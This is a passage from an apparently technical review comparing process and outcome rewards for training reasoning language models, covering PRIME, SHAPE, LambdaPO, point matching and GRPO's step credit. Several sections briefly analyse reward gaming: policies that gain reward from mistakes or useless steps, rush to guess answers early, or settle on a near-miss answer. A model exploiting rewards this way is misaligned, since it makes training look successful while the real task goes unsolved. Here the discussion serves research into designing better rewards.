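Step 2 is true but contributes nothing, so it earns the full reward for correctness and none for progress. Lightman and colleagues' annotators might have labeled it neutral, and the trainer would then have to decide whether to count it as good or bad.

The measures disagree most at step 4. Under the rule of Uesato and colleagues, the repair and the correct final line both get 0 because the solution already contains a mistake. A policy rewarded only by these labels would have no incentive to check its work. Progress gives the repair the largest reward in the solution, but the total reward for making the mistake and then fixing it is only +0.1. Writing 17 × 4 = 68 in the first place would have received the same reward, since it would also have raised the chance from 0.8 to 0.9.

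The false step 3 will probably get a positive hard label because at least one of eight continuations is likely to recover from it. Its soft label would be about 0.3, which is lower because of the mistake but still positive. If the trainer uses the soft labels as rewards without subtracting the previous value, the mistake increases the total reward.

### Token rewards from two models

Another kind of reward needs neither step labels nor continuations. A trainer takes a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a second model $\pi_\phi$, usually a trained copy of it. The reward for token $y_t$ after prompt $x$ is

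$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale. With $\beta = 0.05$, a token that $\pi_\phi$ gives a probability of 0.6 and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives 0.3 earns $0.05 \times \log 2$, or about 0.035. A token that both models consider nearly certain earns almost nothing.

Liu and colleagues explain that this method needs labels only for whole responses. The token rewards add up to a score $R_\phi(y)$ for the response, and training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that correct responses score higher than incorrect ones. This training also produces a score for each token as a by-product.

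The connection to progress becomes clear from the running total. Because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1, the rewards up to token $k$ satisfy

$$\sum_{t \le k} r_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R_\phi(y)/\beta} \,\big|\, x, y_{\le k}\big].$$

The right-hand side is a kind of average score over the reference model's possible continuations, with extra weight on the higher-scoring ones. Each token's reward is the change in this average. The reference model therefore acts as the prover, and a learned score replaces the checked answer.

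This running total can serve as a potential, but its final value is $R_\phi(y)$ instead of zero. The token rewards therefore add a learned outcome score to the return, and the policy-invariance theorem doesn't apply.

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), uses these rewards in reinforcement learning. It keeps training $\pi_\phi$ on the policy's new rollouts and their checked outcomes so that the reward model stays up to date as the policy changes. The extra computation comes from running two models over every rollout and updating one of them.

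### The answer when reasoning stops early

A trainer can also cut the reasoning off at several points, force the model to answer each time and check the answers. Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, use this to train a model that has to work within different token budgets. If $r_j$ is 1 when the answer at cutoff $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise, the reward at that cutoff is

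$$R_j = r_j + \lambda\,(r_j - r_{j-1}), \qquad r_0 = 0,$$

with $\lambda = 0.3$ (a different $\lambda$ from the one in PPO). The second term pays for turning a wrong answer into a right one and penalizes the reverse.

Over $M$ cutoffs, the changes telescope to the last result, so the average reward is $\frac{1}{M}\sum_j r_j + \frac{\lambda}{M} r_M$. With four cutoffs, an attempt that is right only at the last averages 0.325, while one that is right at the first three but wrong at the last averages 0.75. This reward makes sense if a user may stop the model at any time, but it fits poorly if only the final answer matters.

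The measure also differs from progress. A plan may greatly improve the chance of eventual success, and so earn a reward for progress, even though an answer forced right after it would probably be wrong.

Rahman and colleagues compute a separate advantage for each cutoff by subtracting the expected reward at that cutoff from the reward obtained there. Their loss multiplies each advantage by the probability ratio of the whole trace, so it does not single out the tokens between two cutoffs. They estimate that their training takes about 1.5 times as much compute as GRPO.

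The evidence for this reward is weak. In one ablation, adding it raised accuracy on MATH from 61.2% to 61.5%, but elsewhere in the same paper, removing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

### Overlap with a reference solution

The cheapest proxy compares the response with a written solution. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaPO*, use ROUGE-L, a measure originally designed for evaluating summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If this sequence has length $\ell$, the response $o$ has length $|o|$ and the reference $y^*$ has length $|y^*|$, then

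$$P = \frac{\ell}{|o|}, \qquad Q = \frac{\ell}{|y^*|}, \qquad R_{\text{sem}} = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}.$$

Yuan and colleagues add a weighted $R_{\text{sem}}$ to the rewards for accuracy and format. It gives one score to the whole rollout, so it does not distinguish between steps, although they call it a dense reward. Its finer scale lets two wrong responses get different rewards.

Overlap with the reference is a poor measure of correctness. Suppose the reference reads "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408", which is 15 tokens if each number and symbol counts as one. A response that copies it but ends in 418 scores 0.93. The correct solution "17 × 25 = 425, 425 − 17 = 408" shares only six tokens in order and scores 0.48. If the overlap reward has a small weight, the accuracy reward still puts the correct response ahead. But in a group where every rollout fails, the update favors the rollouts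 that copy the reference most closely.

*LambdaPO* also changes how the advantage is computed. It compares each rollout with every other one in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i}(R_i - R_j)\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \pi_\theta(o_i) - \log \pi_\theta(o_j)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\tau$ a temperature. A rollout's wins and losses therefore count for more when the policy considered it the more likely of the two. If a correct rollout's log-probability is 5 lower than a wrong one's and $\tau = 1$, the correct one gets only 0.7% of the reward difference from that comparison, while the wrong one takes over 99% of the penalty. The method strongly discourages confident mistakes but does little to reinforce an unlikely success.

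A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 76.5% accuracy with LambdaPO and 75.4% with GRPO. In another comparison, GRPO's reward fell to nearly zero after step 1,200, while LambdaPO stayed stable. Yuan and colleagues credit the pairwise comparison for this stability. By their description, LambdaPO changes both the advantage and the reward, so these results do not show what overlap contributes. In a separate ablation, overlap helped on AIME, but they chart the result without giving the size of the gain.

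### SHAPE: forced answers as a potential

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, combine early stopping with progress. Their method processes each rollout in five stages.

1. It cuts the rollout into segments at tokens where the policy's entropy is high, on the assumption that these mark decisions. The smaller models get 8 segments and the largest gets 16.
2. At each boundary, it stops the reasoning and samples several short answers, eight in the reported analyses. The share that are correct is the potential $\Phi$.
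3. It gives each segment a discount that falls with its length $L_k$:
$$\gamma_k = \max\Big(\gamma_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{L_k}{L_{\text{ref}}}(1-\gamma_{\min})\Big),$$
where $L_{\text{ref}}$ is a chosen reference length and $\gamma_{\min} = 0.9$.
4. It adds the discounted change in potential to the outcome reward, with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.3:
$$A_k = R + \alpha\,\big(\gamma_k \Phi_{k+1} - \Phi_k\big),$$
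where $\Phi_k$ and $\Phi_{k+1}$ are the potentials before and after the segment.
5. It multiplies $A_k$ by a weight for each token, so that tokens with above-average entropy within the segment get more of the credit or blame.

The forced answers take little compute because each has at most 16 tokens. Eight answers at each of eight boundaries total at most about 1,000 tokens, whereas each full continuation could take thousands. Ai and colleagues report that training with eight segments took 1.17 times as much compute as training with one.

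The shaping term equals the gain in potential minus a penalty of $(1-\gamma_k)\Phi_{k+1}$. If a segment of the full reference length raises the potential from 0.625 to 0.875, the discount is 0.9 and the term is $0.25 - 0.0875 = 0.1625$. If the segment were half as long, the penalty would be half as large and the term would be about 0.21. The useless second step in the earlier example would receive a penalty of up to 0.08, because the penalty applies even when the potential stays the same.

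Ai and colleagues deliberately give up policy-invariant shaping because they want shorter reasoning. They prove that with $\alpha < 0.5$ every correct rollout has a higher total reward than every incorrect one. This guarantee is weaker because it ranks individual rollouts and doesn't establish which policy has the highest average reward. Even with $\gamma_k = 1$, the formula would credit each segment only with its own change in potential, so it would favor segments that make an immediate answer possible over segments that help later.

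On three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, SHAPE scored 2.6 to 3.8 points higher than GRPO on average across five mathematics benchmarks and used 23–32% fewer tokens. The ablations on one of the smaller models give some idea of where the savings came from:

| Version | Tokens on AIME 2024 | Tokens on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8,772 | 8,109 |
| SHAPE | 6,164 | 5,425 |
| Without entropy-based segments | 6,380 | 5,590 |
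| Without token weights | 6,080 | 5,250 |
| Same discount of 0.9 for every segment | 6,955 | 6,610 |
| $\gamma_{\min} = 0.95$ | 6,340 | 5,769 |
| $\gamma_{\min} = 0.8$ | 5,720 | 5,010 |
| $\gamma_{\min} = 0.7$ | 4,580 | 3,920 |

Removing the entropy-based cuts or the token weights hardly affected response length. A fixed discount of 0.9 penalizes every segment at the highest rate, yet it produced longer responses, presumably because shortening a segment no longer reduced the penalty. Ai and colleagues report that performance collapsed with $\gamma_{\min} = 0.7$, as the penalty led the model to cut its reasoning short.

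They attribute the collapse to a change in the reward's sign. A segment that raises the potential from 7/8 to 1 should earn a positive reward, which requires a discount above 0.875. They conclude that collapse is inevitable at 0.7. But they report no collapse at 0.8, which is also below this threshold, so a discount below 0.875 is evidently not enough to cause collapse.

None of these runs sets the discount to 1, so the ablation does not separate the benefit of measuring progress from the effect of penalizing length. A test that varied the number of segments is more informative. Accuracy rose from one segment to eight and then leveled off, which suggests that the intermediate checks helped.

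SHAPE also reduced degenerate outputs. On hard problems, GRPO's responses clustered near the 32,000-token limit, which Ai and colleagues attribute to loops and incoherent text. SHAPE largely removed this cluster, and they credit its length penalty with ending hopeless attempts early. But the penalty is proportional to the potential, so it is zero for a segment of any length when the model has no chance of answering correctly. The policy may instead have learned to write shorter responses on problems it could solve and generalized this to hard ones.

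Ai and colleagues compare SHAPE with an earlier method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), which adds $\alpha(R - \Phi_k)$ to the outcome reward. A successful rollout earns a larger bonus when the potential $\Phi_k$ is low, and they argue that this encourages a policy to lower its potential deliberately. But $\Phi_k$ depends only on the text before the segment, so it acts as a baseline, and a policy that lowers its chance of success also earns the bonus less often. They did observe more frequent drops in potential late in MRT training, with sharp spikes, while drops became steadily rarer under SHAPE, but noise in the updates could produce the same pattern.

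### How a reward differs from a critic

A critic also scores partial solutions, and its score can equal a progress model's estimate. But the trainer uses the critic's score only as a baseline, whereas it includes an intermediate reward in the return that the policy is trained to maximize.

*VinePPO* (2024) shows how close the two can be. It replaces PPO's learned critic with extra rollouts. From a partial solution $s_t$, the current policy generates $K$ continuations $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$, and their average reward estimates the value:

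$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k).$$

*Math-Shepherd* computes its soft labels in almost the same way, but uses a separate completer and trains a reward model on the results. *VinePPO* uses the estimates only to assign credit for a reward the designer has already chosen.

In the 17 × 24 example, the estimates after the five steps are 0.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 1. If they serve as a critic's predictions, the solution still has a return of 1, and the differences between them show which steps helped. If the trainer uses them as rewards, they add up to 3.8. A direct solution with estimates of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 gets only 2.7, so the policy would get more reward by including the useless remark and the mistake.

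### The step credit already in GRPO

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) shows that it can still distinguish between steps to some extent when several rollouts begin with the same tokens.

The argument is simple. If a set $S$ of rollouts shares a prefix, each token in it has the same context and the same probability in all of them, so the gradient of its log-probability, $g$, is also the same. The combined update for that token is

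$$\sum_{i \in S} \hat A_i\, g = |S|\,\bar A_S\, g,$$

where $\bar A_S$ is the average advantage in the set. The shared prefix is therefore scored by the average result of the rollouts that continue from it, which is a small-sample estimate of its value. The equivalence is exact if the trainer averages over all tokens in the group, as *DAPO* does, and makes one update per batch, so that clipping plays no role.

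In the earlier group of four rollouts, A was correct and had an advantage of +1, while C was wrong and had −1. If both start with the same 100 tokens, their updates cancel on those tokens, so C's sound opening is not penalized. After they diverge, every token of C gets the full −1.

How much this matters depends on how much text the rollouts share. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six rollouts and found some overlap in all but 12 of 6,700 groups. A single shared opening word counts as overlap, so this result is weak evidence of how many steps receive separate credit. They also found that the proportion of tokens in common prefixes rose sharply as performance leveled off and the rollouts became more alike.

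They see a flaw in this hidden credit. In their example, six rollouts have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. Those three average 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so the opening gets a normalized advantage of −0.22. This is multiplied by three because three rollouts contain the opening. The update therefore makes the opening of the third rollout less likely, even though that rollout has the highest reward. Their variant, $\lambda$-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that share it.

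Lowering the probability of that opening is reasonable for the current policy, since the opening usually leads to a below-average result. It is a mistake only if the policy could soon learn to continue the opening well. Dividing by the number of rollouts increases exploration but makes the update a less faithful estimate of the policy gradient. *Rewarding Progress* addresses a similar problem by measuring success under a different prover.

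$\lambda$-GRPO found and kept the best path more often than GRPO in all six settings of a small artificial task designed to trigger the problem. On mathematics benchmarks, it outperformed GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons and reached its best validation accuracy in less than half as many steps. Sullivan and Koller tested only two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and some of the benchmarks are so small that individual differences are uncertain.

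Because GRPO already assigns this hidden credit to steps, an experiment that compares it with a process reward compares two forms of step credit. The process reward can add the most after the rollouts diverge, where GRPO has only one outcome for each continuation.

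## Whether denser rewards reduce noise and speed learning

The case for intermediate rewards is strongest when a problem takes many steps. Suppose a policy gets each of $n$ steps right independently with probability $p$, and the final answer is correct only if every step is. A rollout then succeeds with probability $p^n$. At $p = 0.8$, this is 17% for 8 steps and 0.47% for 24. The chance that all 16 rollouts in a group fail, which gives GRPO no signal, rises from 5% to 93%, even though the average 24-step rollout gets about 19 steps right.

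The argument that step rewards speed up training has five premises:

1. Success becomes exponentially rarer as problems get longer.
2. Rare success makes the outcome-reward gradient noisy.
3. A step reward can recognize what a failed rollout got right, which makes the gradient less noisy.
4. A less noisy gradient leads to faster learning.
5. The policy that earns the most step reward also solves the most problems.

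### Signal and noise when success is rare

The signal-to-noise ratio of a gradient estimate is the size of its average divided by its standard deviation. To see how rare success affects it, suppose a single parameter controls the success of every step through a logistic function. The log-probability gradient is then $1-p$ for a correct step and $-p$ for a wrong one. With an outcome reward and no baseline, a failed rollout contributes 0 and a successful one contributes $n(1-p)$. If $P = p^n$ is the chance of success, the ratio is

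$$\text{SNR} = \sqrt{\frac{P}{1-P}} \approx p^{n/2} \quad \text{when } P \text{ is small.}$$

At $p = 0.8$, the ratio is 0.45 for an 8-step problem and 0.07 for a 24-step one. Averaging over $N$ rollouts multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt{N}$, so a ratio of 1 requires 5 rollouts for the shorter problem and 211 for the longer one.

In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) prove that the $p^{n/2}$ scaling holds more generally and compare it with results for two kinds of partial credit. One gives the whole rollout a single score equal to the share of steps it got right, and the other rewards each step separately. The table applies their formulas to the one-parameter example.

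| Reward | SNR, 8 steps | SNR, 24 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Share of correct steps, given to the whole rollout (independent steps) | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Separate reward for each step, where each depends on all earlier ones | 1.17 | 0.91 |
| Separate reward for each step, independent steps | 5.7 | 9.8 |

With a separate reward for each of $n$ steps, the signal-to-noise ratio grows as $\sqrt{n}$ if the steps are independent, because a longer rollout gives more evidence. If each step depends on all the earlier ones, the ratio levels off, because most rollouts fail before they reach the later steps. In general, the ratio scales as the mean of $C$ divided by its standard deviation, where $C$ is the number of steps a rollout completes. The worst case is a long chain followed by many steps that all depend on it. Most rollouts then complete very little and a few complete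 nearly everything, so the ratio falls as $n^{-1/2}$, which is still much slower than an exponential decline.

The theorem leaves out the baseline that GRPO subtracts, which is the average reward. In the 24-step example with independent steps, subtracting it leaves the figure for the outcome reward at 0.07, raises the figure for the shared score from 0.10 to 0.70, and lowers the figure for separate rewards from 9.8 to 3.3. The outcome reward is therefore still weak, but separate rewards improve on a single graded score by much less than the table suggests.

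A high ratio also doesn't show that the average gradient is correct. When steps depend on each other, an early step matters partly because it makes later ones possible. If the trainer credits each step only with its own reward, the gradient misses this contribution. In the sequential 24-step example, the average gradient is then about a fifth of what it is with the shared score. In a real model, the missing part would mostly concern early steps.

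The exponential decline assumes that errors are never corrected, but reasoning models can correct a wrong step and still reach the right answer. The decline also becomes less steep as training raises $p$. At $p = 0.95$, the policy solves 29% of 24-step problems.

Rare success would slow learning even without noise. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the spread of rewards across the responses a policy is likely to write. This reward variance differs from the variance of the gradient estimate. For a reward of 1 or 0 it equals $P(1-P)$, which is 0.14 in the 8-step example and 0.0047 in the 24-step one. They prove that when it is low, the gradient itself is small and stays small for a while. Even with exact gradients, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power $-1/3$.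 Other things being equal, this lower bound is about three times as high for 24 steps as for 8. (GRPO offsets part of the effect by dividing by the standard deviation, but it cannot do so when every reward in the group is the same.)

Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can learn arbitrarily more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from a much less accurate one if the accurate model barely separates the policy's likely responses. The same reward model may work well for one policy and poorly for another. The result also applies to step rewards, so a policy would learn slowly from a process reward model that gave nearly every step a score of 0.95, however well it ranked the steps.

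### Progressive point matching

Fu and colleagues designed progressive point matching to reward partial progress without changing which policies are optimal. It needs one reference solution per problem. A language model extracts the intermediate results that the solution depends on, usually 6 to 12 of them, with the final answer as the last. During training, the trainer cuts each rollout into segments, and a judge model reads the rollout up to the end of each segment and counts the reference points it has reached. If the count after segment $k$ is $\phi_k$, the segment earns

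$$r_k = \phi_k - \phi_{k-1}, \qquad \phi_0 = 0.$$

Once a rollout reaches a point, that point still counts as reached afterward, so an accurate judge never gives a negative reward, and a false or useless segment gets a reward of zero.

On its own, this count would favor the reference route. If a solution has ten points, a rollout that finds a shortcut might reach only the answer and two other points, scoring 3, while a failed rollout that follows the reference closely might score 9. Fu and colleagues therefore build a graph of which points depend on which, and count a point as reached once the rollout has reached every point that depends on it. Because every point leads to the answer, a correct answer earns all ten. The solution "17 × 25 = 425, 425 − 17 = 408", which scored poorly on overlap with a reference, would get full credit under this rule.

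This preserves the optimum because the segment rewards telescope to the final count $\phi_K$, which equals the number of points $n$ only if the rollout reaches the answer. If some policy always reaches the answer, the highest possible average total reward is $n$, and only policies that always succeed achieve it. These are also the optimal policies under the outcome reward.

Progressive point matching keeps the final count for failed rollouts, whereas potential-based shaping subtracts the final potential and so acts only as a baseline. Keeping the count gives the policy a direction for improvement even when every rollout fails, but the proof then has to assume that a perfect policy exists. Suppose instead that the best available policy solves half of a set of ten-point problems and reaches 2 points on the rest, for an average of 6. Another solves 40% and reaches 8 points on the rest, for an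 average of 8.8. Training would favor the second, even though it solves fewer problems. A tight token limit can create this situation by putting perfect performance out of reach.

The implementation also weakens the guarantee in two ways. First, the trainer credits each segment with its own reward plus the outcome reward, while the proof is about the total. Second, the prompt for building the graph includes an instruction not to let a final answer make specific derivations redundant. Unless the trainer adds the rule for correct answers separately, some correct solutions that use different derivations would get less than full credit.

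To check the judge, Fu and colleagues put increasingly long parts of the reference solution in the policy's prompt and let the policy continue. If the judge's count is good, it should rise with the policy's success rate. The rank correlation between the two was 0.856 with a judge prompt chosen for this purpose and 0.768 with an ordinary grading prompt.

### Results on long and hard problems

Fu and colleagues ran the cleanest test, using tasks whose steps are easy to check. In Multi-Countdown, a model solves $n$ separate arithmetic puzzles, combining four numbers to reach a target in each, and earns the outcome reward only if every answer is right. The advantage of progressive point matching over outcome rewards grew exponentially with $n$. When the model had to apply matrix operations in sequence, the advantage grew more slowly with $n$, as the theorem predicts.

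GSM-Infinite, a generator of synthetic word problems, is closer to ordinary reasoning because the response has no built-in turns. Here $n$ is the length of the shortest route from the given facts to the answer. The table shows the success rates of a 1.7-billion-parameter model after 400 million training tokens.

| Method | $n=8$ | $n=16$ | $n=24$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
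| Outcome reward | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Judge's rating of each segment's correctness | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Point matching, one score per rollout | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Point matching, separate segment rewards | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Separate segment rewards did slightly worse than the outcome reward on the shortest problems but much better on longer ones. At $n = 24$, only the separate rewards clearly beat the outcome reward, in line with the signal-to-noise argument. Each run stopped after a fixed amount of training, so the comparison measures learning speed more than final performance. Models trained with PURE, another method that uses step scores, also learned faster than models trained on outcomes alone.

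However, the success rates before training do not fit the exponential model. If 13.4% at $n = 8$ reflected eight equally hard steps, the rate would be 1.8% at $n = 16$ and 0.24% at $n = 24$, but it was 5.6% at both. The untrained model may sometimes have guessed, since many answers are small whole numbers. If all problems were equally hard, about 60% of groups of 16 would contain a correct answer at a 5.6% success rate, so a shortage of successes does not fully explain why outcome training stalled. It may have stalled partly because the successes were lucky guesses, from which the model learns little about solving the problem.

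An ablation at $n = 24$ shows how much the gain depends on the rest of the recipe:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 19.1% |
| Without excluding truncated rollouts | 17.1% |
| Segment length proportional to the rollout's length | 14.8% |
| With division by the group's standard deviation | 7.1% |
| Without the outcome reward | 6.3% |

Without the outcome reward, the model barely improved on its starting rate. Fu and colleagues found that adding the outcome reward helped the policy learn to format its answer and finish within the token limit. The segment rewards and the outcome reward worked much better together than either did alone. Restoring GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation also removed nearly all of the gain, so adding segment rewards to standard GRPO might bring no benefit.

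Results on real mathematics problems were mixed. Fu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems from the Polaris dataset with a limit of 8,192 tokens, then tested it with about twice that limit. One comparison method, Verifree, rewards reasoning that makes the reference solution more probable. The figures are success rates on a single attempt. HMMT, like AIME, is a mathematics competition.

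| Method | Training problems | Test problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.6% | 41.6% | 51.0% | 34.6% |
| GRPO with outcome reward | 20.3% | 44.1% | 56.0% | 35.4% |
| Verifree | 23.8% | 46.1% | 56.9% | 35.8% |
| Point matching | 25.8% | 45.9% | 53.5% | 37.9% |

Point matching did best on the training problems and on HMMT, but it trailed the outcome reward on AIME. Each competition has only 30 problems, so a gap of 2.5 percentage points is less than one problem. The contrast with direct imitation of the reference solutions is clearer, since imitation reduced the AIME score to 9.8%.

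The argument for dense rewards matters most when a policy almost never succeeds. Fu and colleagues selected 382 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 16 times in a row but had sometimes solved when given the beginning of a solution. About 0.2% of rollouts contributed to the update with outcome rewards, compared with about 95% with point matching. They trained with a limit of 4,096 tokens, at which the untrained model never succeeded, and tested at about 16,000. The success rate was 0.4% both before training and after GRPO, 1.2% after training with a method that starts half the attempts from part of the reference solution, and 3.5% after point matching. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose from 2.3% to 14.8%. These figures come from the training problems, so they show that the reward gives a usable signal but not that the skill generalizes.

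The rule for alternative routes mattered at this length. On the same problems, a variant without the rule had a success rate of 2.1%, and a variant that required the policy to reach the points in the reference order had a success rate of 0.04%.

Doubling the training limit to 8,192 tokens did not clearly help. The success rate on one attempt was slightly higher, at 3.9%, but the chance of at least one success in eight attempts fell to 12.5%. The policy had begun to write short responses and guess the answer early. Fu and colleagues suggest that the longer limit left just enough room to succeed, so the policy learned to rush, whereas at 4,096 tokens it could earn only intermediate points. The rule that a correct answer earns every point may have contributed, because a lucky guess then earns as many points as a full derivation. Fu and colleagues expect the rushing to disappear when the limit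 is generous, but they did not test this on these problems.

### Why another theorem finds little difference

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards, provided the data cover the relevant behavior. This result seems to contradict the argument for dense rewards.

They consider a fixed dataset of rollouts with $H$ steps, each labeled only with its total reward. The learner looks for step rewards whose sums match the totals, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from enough receipts. It then trains a policy on the inferred step rewards. For any policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated average reward is at most of order

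$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}},$$

where $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of rollouts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes an action in some state and how often the data contain that action in that state.

Surprisingly, $C$ compares single steps, even though the labels describe whole rollouts. Errors in the inferred step rewards could in principle cancel in the total and go unnoticed. But if many rollouts pass through the same state by different routes, the data combine different beginnings with different endings. Errors before and after that state cannot cancel in every combination, so accurate totals imply accurate partial sums.

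In text generation, rollouts almost never reach the same state after they diverge, because the state includes every earlier token. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step coverage at the token level is essentially coverage of whole responses. If a policy that always succeeds learns from the rollouts of one that succeeds with probability $p^n$ over $n$ steps, then $C$ is at least $1/p^n$. At $p = 0.8$, this is 212 for 24 steps and about 5 billion for 100. The bound still holds, but $C$ now includes the exponential growth that Fu and colleagues describe. The growth could be polynomial if different texts that establish the same result counted as the same state. Fu and colleagues' reasoning points rely on a similar idea.

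The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, but a correct answer often requires every step to succeed. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves that when rewards add up, about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts are necessary and sufficient to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, given good coverage. The known lower bound with step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so outcome labels require about $H$ times as many rollouts. When every step must succeed, some tasks require on the order of $2^H$ rollouts, even with a coverage coefficient of at most 2.

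A lock with 24 two-way switches illustrates the difference between rewarding only the outcome and labeling each step. Random attempts set each switch correctly half of the time, so every correct setting appears often in the data. But the outcome is nearly always "still locked", so the learner finds out almost nothing about any one switch. Ren and Xie's bound implies that a learner can need more than 4 million attempts to do reasonably well on such a task. With a label for each switch, the learner can work out the whole combination from a single attempt.

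Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, reach a similar conclusion for the kind of algorithm that trains language models. They analyze a simplified model that writes $N$ tokens, with $k$ choices for each, and has one correct response per prompt. If the model already writes that response with probability $\alpha$, the number of reward checks needed for outcome training grows as $1/\alpha$. When the starting model is no more likely than chance to write the correct response, this can reach $k^N$, while with process rewards the number grows as $Nk$. For 24 tokens with two choices each, these terms are about 17 million and 48. They reconcile this with the theorem of Jia and colleagues by explaining that inferring a reward model from data may be efficient, but finding a high-scoring response can still take exponentially many checks.

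This process reward is much stronger than those in most training runs. It is never wrong, and it checks the response after every token, so the learner can try different tokens until one passes before moving on to the next. A process reward model that scores finished rollouts provides the labels but doesn't allow this search.

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) finds a smaller gap between outcome and process supervision, of order $n/\log n$ for chains of $n$ steps, which grows a little more slowly than the length of the chain. Overall, the benefit is modest when the data cover the important states and rewards add up, but it can be exponential when success requires a rare combination of steps.

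Jia and colleagues also prove that using any policy's advantage function as the step reward leads to the same optimal policy as the original reward. The advantage function measures how much an action changes that policy's expected return. Rewarding the expected return from an action directly can make a worse policy optimal. This supports rewarding the change in the chance of success instead of the chance itself, although the proof again concerns total reward over the rollout.

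### Learning behavior the model rarely produces

Clay and colleagues tested the effect of a finer reward directly. For their film-quotation task, they added a dense reward based on the edit distance $D$, the number of single-character changes that would turn the response into the quotation:

$$r = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{D}{\text{length of the longer text}}\Big).$$

They also trained a model on one AIME problem. A judge model checked the solution for five milestones, with rewards of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. Later milestones had larger rewards to keep the policy from settling on partial solutions. A correct answer received a reward of 1 regardless of the method. The table shows how often each model produced the exact target.

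| Model and task | Before training | Outcome reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

Both dense rewards score the whole response, so they don't show which tokens deserve credit. They help by giving a near miss a higher advantage than a complete miss, which moves the policy toward the target in stages. This finer scale is not always enough, since the 8-billion-parameter model never produced the quotation under either reward.

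Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behavior that the starting model almost never produces. Their AIME experiment shows that this is possible under favorable conditions. They wrote milestones for a single problem, then tested the model on that same problem. A general process reward would have to recognize useful steps in thousands of problems without milestones written for each one.

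The dense reward could do worse than the outcome reward when a model was already likely to succeed. Clay and colleagues fine-tuned models on the quotation before reinforcement learning, which raised Qwen3-1.7B's starting rate to 14%. It then reached 98.7% with the outcome reward but produced fewer exact matches with the dense reward, probably because the dense reward scores a close approximation almost as high as an exact match. The target spells "youre" without an apostrophe, so a response that is perfect except for adding one scores 0.986. Correcting it gains only 0.014, compared with a full point under the outcome reward. The AIME reward avoids this by giving 1 for the correct answer and 0.6 for the most common near miss, and the fine-tuned model did about equally well with both rewards on the AIME problem.

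The near-miss credit can also make training look more successful than it is. Clay and colleagues trained another version of the model to avoid the correct AIME answer and then applied the dense reward. The average reward rose to about 0.6, but the model never gave the right answer. They interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps, but a policy that always gave the near-miss answer would also earn 0.6.

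### Gains from random rewards

A higher test score after training does not prove that the model learned anything from the reward. Clay and colleagues trained models with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved on two mathematics benchmarks when trained on 100 mathematics prompts. With 10,000 varied prompts, it barely improved on one benchmark and got worse on the other.

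The same treatment damaged OLMo 3, a model from a different family. After about 400 steps on 100 mathematics prompts, its accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction following dropped by only 2 or 3 points. With varied prompts, all three abilities collapsed at about the time entropy surged.

Clay and colleagues explain that a policy samples its most probable responses most often, so these collect the most reward by chance. On a narrow set of prompts, this strengthens the model's existing habits, which can help or hurt depending on whether those habits are good. The explanation is incomplete, because the expected policy gradient is zero when the reward doesn't depend on the response. This strengthening must come from sampling noise or from other parts of the algorithm, such as clipping.

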